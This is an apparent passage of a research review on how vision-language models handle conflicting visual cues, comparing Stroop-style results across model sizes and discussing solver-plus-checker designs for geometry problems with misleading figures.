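Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models*, tested 47 models on 4,410 tasks based on the Stroop test and similar tests. They measured the congruency effect, which is accuracy when two cues agree minus accuracy when they conflict. "Computation" in the title means the number of parameters, not the length of the reasoning.

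| Tasks | Cues agree | Cues conflict | Congruency effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.2% | 56.7% | 28.5 points |
| Harder, mostly with a second conflict | 63.4% | 29.7% | 33.7 points |

On the standard tasks, the effect was large in small models and nearly absent in the largest. On the harder tasks, small models guessed both when the cues agreed and when they conflicted. Large models did better than guessing when the cues agreed and worse when they conflicted, so the misleading cue often determined their answers. The title is therefore too strong. Larger models resolved easy conflicts better, but on hard ones, greater size mainly made models capable enough to be misled. Larger models also tend to be trained differently, so size may not be the only cause.

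This does not necessarily contradict the finding on Distract-Bench that reasoning-trained models were more easily distracted than their base models, because those comparisons kept model size fixed and changed the training. The tasks also differ. A Stroop question specifies which feature to report and takes one step to answer. In the problem with the three circles, the model has to work out that the 30° label is irrelevant, and the solution takes several steps.

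Larger size also doesn't reliably protect a model once it has written a long chain of reasoning. When Shi and colleagues swapped images mid-reasoning, the 235-billion-parameter thinking model did no better after its own reminder than the 8-billion-parameter one. Testing several sizes of one model, with and without reasoning, on both kinds of task would separate the two effects.

### Calculating with code and checking against the figure

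A program that computes (p + q)/2 can't be swayed by how a parabola looks. It would return 0.01 for variant 07 every time, provided that it got the right coordinates. A separate tool could then measure T in the figure, and a checker could apply a simple rule:

If |calculated value − measured value| ≤ measurement error, keep the calculated value. Otherwise, check the inputs and the axes.

On a plot with 100 pixels per unit, a three-pixel error is 0.03 units, so a measurement of 0.00 is consistent with 0.01, and the checker keeps the more precise number. The picture is still accurate enough to expose large mistakes, so the checker would catch the misread sign that leads to −1.99.

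Several systems for building geometry problems contain parts of this arrangement. In *FormalAnalyticGeo* (2026), the tool that measures a diagram is not given the equations, because a model that had both would solve the problem analytically and skip the measuring. This is a practical reason to keep the sources apart, as the separate runs do. *Synthesizing Multimodal Geometry Datasets from Scratch* (2026) describes running the code that plots a figure and using the resulting coordinates to check the stated lengths, angles and numerical answers. The verifier in *How RL Unlocks the Aha Moment in Geometric Interleaved Reasoning* (2026) compares each reasoning step with a structured list of the figure's points, lines and relations, so it can catch steps that look plausible in the picture but are wrong.

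All three systems have an exact description of the figure because they drew it themselves. A user's screenshot comes without one, so a model would first have to read the figure, a step where many of the errors arise. A checker would also raise false alarms on figures that aren't to scale, such as the triangle with sides 5, 4 and 3 drawn with an angle of 120°. No published trial appears to have tested a solver and a checker together on misleading figures and counted both the errors they fix and the correct answers they reject.
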